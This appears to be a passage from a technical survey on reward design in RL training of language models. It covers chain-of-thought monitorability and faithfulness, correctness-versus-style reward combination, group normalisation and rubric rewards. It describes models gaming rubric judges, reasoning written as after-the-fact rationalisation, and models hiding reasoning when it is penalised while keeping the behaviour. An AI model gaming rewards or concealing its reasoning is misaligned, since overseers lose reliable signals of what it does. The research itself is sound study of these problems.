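A chain of thought can be useful to a developer even if it isn't complete, as long as it reveals what swayed the model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured this mainly by adding hints to questions. A monitor, which is another language model, then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

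share of influenced responses caught × share of other responses cleared

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gives a score of 0.72, while one that flags every response gives 0.

The team trained two small reasoning models with RLVR on different kinds of data. The table shows the average gain in this score on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
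|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, and its size depended on the data. The slowdown is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the early figure is the best score in that period, and a single lucky measurement would raise it and lower the later figure. Training on checkable instructions after everything else also raised the peak score, from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

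Better performance on the tasks didn't consistently come with more revealing reasoning. The smaller model became much less capable when trained only on instructions, although its reasoning became easier to monitor. Training on hard mathematics problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, probably because the model rarely found a right answer to learn from.

The gains don't seem to come from answers relying more on the reasoning. They coincided with less varied responses and more attention, inside the network, to the question, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn that the reasoning could therefore be a rationalisation that happens to look faithful. In a separate test, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. For the larger model, the results closely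 tracked the monitoring score on most tasks, which is more reassuring, but the link was less consistent for the smaller one.

### A faithfulness reward that made no difference

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, also tried rewarding a model, Qwen3-8B, for depending on its reasoning, without success. The model followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. A right decision earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. On a scale where 1 is perfect, decision quality was 0.54 before training, 0.52 after training for accuracy alone and 0.55 with the bonus. These differences were smaller than those between repeat runs of the same training. The model's dependence on its reasoning didn't increase either.

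Mendi and Bent think the bonus measured the wrong thing. Without any reasoning, this model decides to speak almost every time. Cutting the reasoning short pushes it towards that habit, so the decision changes regardless of the reasoning's content. When they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. The model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of text there rather than on its content. The content had a modest effect of its own, but the bonus couldn't isolate it.

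Several other differences may explain why Yu and colleagues succeeded. Most of their puzzles had many possible answers, while this task had two. On many puzzles, their models' reasoning also had little influence on the answer at first, which left plenty of room to improve, whereas Qwen3-8B already seemed to make its decision while reasoning. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could barely predict the decision before the reasoning but predicted it almost perfectly afterwards.

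The two rewards also treat wrong answers differently. The table uses sufficiency for Yu and colleagues' reward, because it is also a pass-or-fail score.

| Response | Yu and colleagues | Mendi and Bent |
|---|---|---|
| Right, passes the reasoning test | 2 | 1.3 |
| Right, fails it | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, passes it | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, fails it | 0 | 0 |

If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, Mendi and Bent's method gives them all a reward of 0, so GRPO has no training signal. Yu and colleagues' method still gives higher rewards to attempts with better reasoning. It also gives a wrong answer with checkable reasoning the same reward as a right answer without it, but this didn't noticeably hurt accuracy in their experiments.

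Yu and colleagues also measure causal importance by cutting reasoning short, without comparing the results against filler text, so part of its rise could be the same illusion. But rewarding causal importance also raised sufficiency, which a need for text alone wouldn't explain. Repeating the filler test on their models would show how much of the improvement is real.

Results are also mixed for models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but the reasoning and the answer increasingly disagreed. For example, a model might argue for one option and then choose another. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer fixed this, but training became unstable when the team also added misleading captions to make the model more robust.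 Agreement doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can write reasoning to fit an answer it had already chosen.

### Training for reasoning that others can check

Sufficiency builds on earlier work on legibility, or how easily someone else can check a solution. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics to write correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, which then learned to reject them. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. With the legibility training, people working under time pressure became better at judging the correct solutions, but the model was less accurate than it could have been.

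*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each step instead of the whole solution. Its questions require combining facts from several documents, and the developers know which facts are needed. In a response that did better than its group, steps that use those facts get full credit and unsupported steps get less. In a response that did worse, the unsupported steps get most of the penalty. This avoids a weakness of ordinary GRPO, which gives every word of a response the same advantage. Compared with earlier RLVR methods, *FaithRL* reduced false answers by 4.7 percentage points and increased correct ones by 1.6.

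Gui and colleagues call such reasoning faithful, but their check shows only that the evidence supports each step. If the zelvamol model had memorised "8 pm" and then quoted the leaflet accurately, every step would still pass their check.

### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the task

Whether a reward on the reasoning does harm depends partly on how it fits with the reward on the output:

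- The two are **aligned** if reasoning that scores well also helps the model get the output right. A reward for correct arithmetic in each step is an example.
- They are **orthogonal** if the model can satisfy the reward on reasoning and still describe accurately what it is doing. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is roughly of this kind.
- They are **in conflict** if an accurate description of what earns the output reward would score badly. Ferreira and colleagues' mathematics task was like this, because using the worked solution raised accuracy but admitting it lowered the score.

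The classification predicts that reasoning becomes less informative mainly in the last case, so a developer can check for that case before training starts. More generally, penalising unwelcome reasoning can lead a model to hide it without changing its behaviour. It is often safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

### Comparing preference and outcome training directly

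No published experiment seems to have trained copies of one model on each kind of reward and compared how faithful their reasoning becomes. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that models trained with RLVR tend to be more faithful than models that don't reason. But those models differ in much more than their rewards, and the survey notes that studies using different methods may contradict each other.

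The nearest thing to a comparison follows one family of models through training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees an answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of its errors that the explanation removes:

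gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 percentage points left to improve, or 30%. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Some explanations were badly misleading. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But it swerved when the men and women changed places.

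For the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published copies from each training stage, the gain rose during later training, which included DPO and then RLVR. It was highest, at 34.3%, in a 32-billion-parameter model after extra RLVR. Because RLVR always came after DPO, the result doesn't show what either would do alone. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also tracks models stage by stage, and reports that alignment training can make them less faithful. But it measures whether a summary sticks to its source text, so it doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues.

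*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the same faithfulness reward for both DPO and GRPO. Comparing these two training methods therefore can't separate the effect of human preferences from the effect of checking the answer.

A proper experiment would start with one model that has learned from examples but hasn't had either kind of reward. The developer would train copies of it with the same algorithm, on the same questions with known answers, and vary two things:

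| | Scores the answer only | Scores the answer and the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | Copy A | Copy B |
| Automatic check | Copy C | Copy D |

If only B became less faithful, the cause would be people's judgments of the reasoning. If both B and D did, the cause would more likely be that the reasoning was scored at all. If both A and B did, the cause would be the use of preferences, even when raters never see the reasoning.

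Each cell needs several runs, because Mendi and Bent found that chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect of a reward. If causal importance varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, five runs per cell would reliably reveal only differences of about 0.1 or more between cells. The developer should also compare copies at similar accuracy and length, since Yu and colleagues found that longer reasoning tends to score higher on both of their measures. The tests should use hints and neutral filler as well as truncated reasoning, so that a copy can't look faithful merely because it needs some text before its answer.

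## Combining correctness and style in one reward

Most assistants need to be both right and pleasant to use, so a developer usually has to combine a reward for correctness with one for style. Let c be 1 if a check finds the response right and 0 if it doesn't, let s be a style score from 0 to 1, and let k set how much style counts. The developer can add the two, or use correctness as a gate so that style counts only in right answers:

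additive reward = c + k × s

gated reward = c × (1 + k × s)

The table applies both to the zelvamol replies, with s at 0 for a plain reply and 1 for a polished one.

| Reply | Additive, k = 0.5 | Additive, k = 1.5 | Gated, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polished, right | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Plain, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds k points for polished style, a plain correct reply gets 1 and a polished wrong one gets k. The wrong reply therefore scores higher when k exceeds 1. Gating, which gives the style points only to correct replies, prevents this at any k.

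Keeping k below 1 also puts the right reply first. But if all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, the additive reward still favours the most polished ones, so the model learns to make its wrong answers more attractive. The gated reward gives all eight 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

Gating works only if the correctness check is sound. If the checker wrongly passes the polished 4 pm reply, that reply scores 1 + k, more than the plain correct reply, however small k is.

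### Why a lower weight on style may not help

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared lower weights with gating in *GDPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by less than half a percentage point. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learned to stay within the limit even for a smaller reward. Answers ran over clearly more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

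Adding a gate, so that only right answers could earn the length reward, raised AIME accuracy under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy on the other four tests stayed the same or fell by about a point. The gate worked better with the team's own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, and raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. Of these four AIME results, only the 57.7% was above the model's score before training, which was 55.4%.

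### When every answer in the group is right

Group normalisation can undo a careful choice of k. If every answer to a question is right, both formulas give 1 + k × s. The group mean is 1 + k × (mean of s), and the standard deviation is k × (standard deviation of s), so

advantage = k × (s − mean of s) / (k × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

The weight k cancels, and the advantage depends only on style. Suppose two of eight right answers are polished, with a style score s of 0.8, and the other six are plainer, with an s of 0.4.

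| k | Rewards (polished, plain) | Advantages | Advantages without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4, 1.2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.15, −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.08, 1.04 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.03, −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.008, 1.004 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.003, −0.001 |

The advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 are the same as in the earlier example, where two answers were right and six were wrong. Training therefore reinforces polish as strongly as it reinforced correctness in that example, even when the rewards differ by only 0.004. If one of the eight answers were wrong, the advantage gap between a polished and a plain right answer at k = 0.01 would fall from 2.31 to about 0.01.

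A model that is right 90% of the time on a question gets all eight answers right 43% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time gets all eight right 92% of the time. As with equal-correctness pairs, more of the training is therefore about style as the model improves.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same cancellation for a small bonus added to answers that agree with the majority. Training software usually adds a constant to the standard deviation, one millionth in their case, so k does matter when it is very small. In the example above, k would have to be about 0.000006 to halve the advantages.

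The effect can be useful if the bonus measures something worth learning. Gwak and Ritter's bonus depended on how the model's uncertainty varied as it reasoned. The bonus could change the reward by at most 0.05, but it raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on four tests by 2.08 percentage points compared with the same training without it.

Training can also penalize right answers in mixed groups. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding other scores to a correctness reward can give a right answer a negative advantage. Suppose k is 0.8 and a group has six polished right answers, one plain right answer and one plain wrong one. The plain right answer gets a reward of 1, below the group mean of 1.475, so training makes it less likely. Gating doesn't help, because it gives the same rewards in this group.

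### Dropping groups or not dividing

One remedy is to drop every group in which all the answers are right. *Olmo 3* already removes groups whose rewards are all identical, but that filter would miss these groups because a style bonus makes their rewards differ, so the developer has to filter on c alone. If the model is right 90% of the time on every question, it then has to generate about three-quarters more groups to fill each batch.

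The other remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages then shrink with k, as the last column of the table shows. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing gives both groups similar advantages, although the answers in the second are nearly tied. In that paper's test, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that when a learned reward model scored the answers, leaving out the division improved quality and variety, because dividing had magnified the noise in close scores.

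But leaving out the division can also keep a model from learning from a small reward. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With the division, 76% of its outputs had the right format, and without it none did. The format reward was probably too small to matter beside the correctness reward.

Their own method partly avoids both problems. It applies k after normalising style, so at k = 0.1 a polished answer in the group where every answer is correct gets 0.17 instead of 1.73. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which would cancel k again if every answer in the batch were correct.

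### Rubrics

For many requests, no program can check the whole answer. A rubric splits the judgment into criteria that a language model scores separately, some about the result and some about the manner. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and define

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric for the zelvamol question might look like this:

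| Criterion | Weight | Plain, right | Polished, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 8 pm as the next time | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Gives the limit of three tablets in 24 hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending more than the leaflet allows | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the user's pain | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Sets out a timetable | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.83** | **0.17** |

This reward is still additive, so with ten optional criteria about manner instead of two, the polished wrong reply would win by 0.51 to 0.49 if it met all ten and the plain one met none. A developer can add a gate by setting the reward to 0 whenever a response fails an essential criterion.

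Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with scoring without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

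Much of the gain may have come from the reference answers. In a separate experiment on HealthBench prompts, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when the judge had the reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on one. The importance labels mattered less. In another comparison, removing them raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

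GPT-4o-mini also judged answers in the main HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes could have scored well there too.

### How models game rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A separate panel of three stronger models checked the results. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

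With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the better judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They often accepted a response that met only half of a criterion, such as one that gives the interval between tablets when the criterion requires both the interval and the daily limit.

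Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

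Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are part of the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should include, and less than 9% was on checking facts or avoiding faults. A model can meet more of the criteria for what to include by writing more, and its longer answers also contained more false claims. The evidence is only a correlation, and the panel members are language models with their own biases. Still, a rubric for the zelvamol question should give points for the right time and subtract points for every false statement.

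*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly dropping some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template but doesn't add the missing penalties. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem by deliberately biasing a judge and observing how training exploits the bias.

Ordinary preferences sometimes work better than a rubric. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) used a rubric of eight criteria, including likelihood of success and quality of communication, to score plans for repairing damage done by an AI agent. People's priorities varied with the situation. A reward model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose better plans than the rubric did, with a lead of 45 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

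### Rewriting responses before scoring them

Another way to keep style out of a preference reward is to have a language model rewrite each response in neutral wording, then score the rewrite. The two zelvamol replies would become "Next tablet at 8 pm, at most three in 24 hours" and "Next tablet at 4 pm, at most six a day". The reward model then has little to compare except the advice, but it must still identify which advice is right.

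Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use this in a system that learns a researcher's taste in research ideas. A separate reward model for each of five researchers, two PhD researchers and three language models, scores the rewritten idea. The rewriter's instructions are to remove hype and unsupported certainty but keep the scientific content and any justified doubt. The total reward is

reward = taste score of the rewrite − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

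The quality penalties cover faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. A judge scores the original text from 0 to 4 on each, and the penalty is (4 − score)/4. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches its maximum of 2 at 4,000.

One of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose ideas from the full system over those from a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons (59%), which could be chance. The quality penalties mattered far more, since the full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against a version without them.

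Gu and colleagues didn't test whether the rewriter preserved content. If the rewriter corrected "4 pm" to "8 pm", the wrong reply would get the right reply's score. A developer can test for this by planting errors in replies and checking that they survive the rewrite. Rewriting replies in a neutral style also removes any reward for kindness, so an assistant that should be kind needs a separate style score based on the original reply.

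### Choosing between checkpoints

Even with a well-designed reward, the checkpoint with the best chat scores may not reason best. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 team prioritized reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's scores before and after its final reinforcement learning show how large the conflict between chat and reasoning can be.

| Test | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|
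| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, corrected for length) | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The team's preference makes sense if users will rely on the model for such problems. A ten-point drop in an AI judge's score also doesn't prove that people would like the answers less. The developer of a companion chatbot might reasonably choose differently. Averaging all the scores is a poor way to decide, because the result depends on how many tests of each kind the developer includes. A clearer method is to set a minimum chat score, confirm it with human raters, and take the most accurate checkpoint above it.

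Mixing tasks during training can reduce the conflict between correctness and style. When the Olmo 3 team trained a smaller model only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model followed those constraints better, but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture that included chat, with a language model as judge, kept both scores high. DeepSeek instead used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training.

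### Reward designs for five tasks

The best design also depends on the task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either alone. The table lists a suggested starting point for each of five tasks.

| Task | Correctness | Style | How to combine them |
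|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Match with the known answer | None, or a small bonus for brevity | Gate, and drop groups in which every answer is right |
| Code patch | Tests, including some the model can't see | Reviewers' preferences on readability | Gate on passing every test |
| Summary | Rubric that checks each claim against the source and lists the points to cover | Preferences between accurate summaries | Gate on having no false claims, then add coverage and style |
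| Medical advice | Expert rubric, with doses and warnings checked against a trusted source | Small bonus for clarity and kindness | Gate on every safety criterion, and leave out answers nobody can check |
| Poem | Check of any requested form or length | Preferences of the intended readers | Preference reward, with a gate only for explicit requirements |
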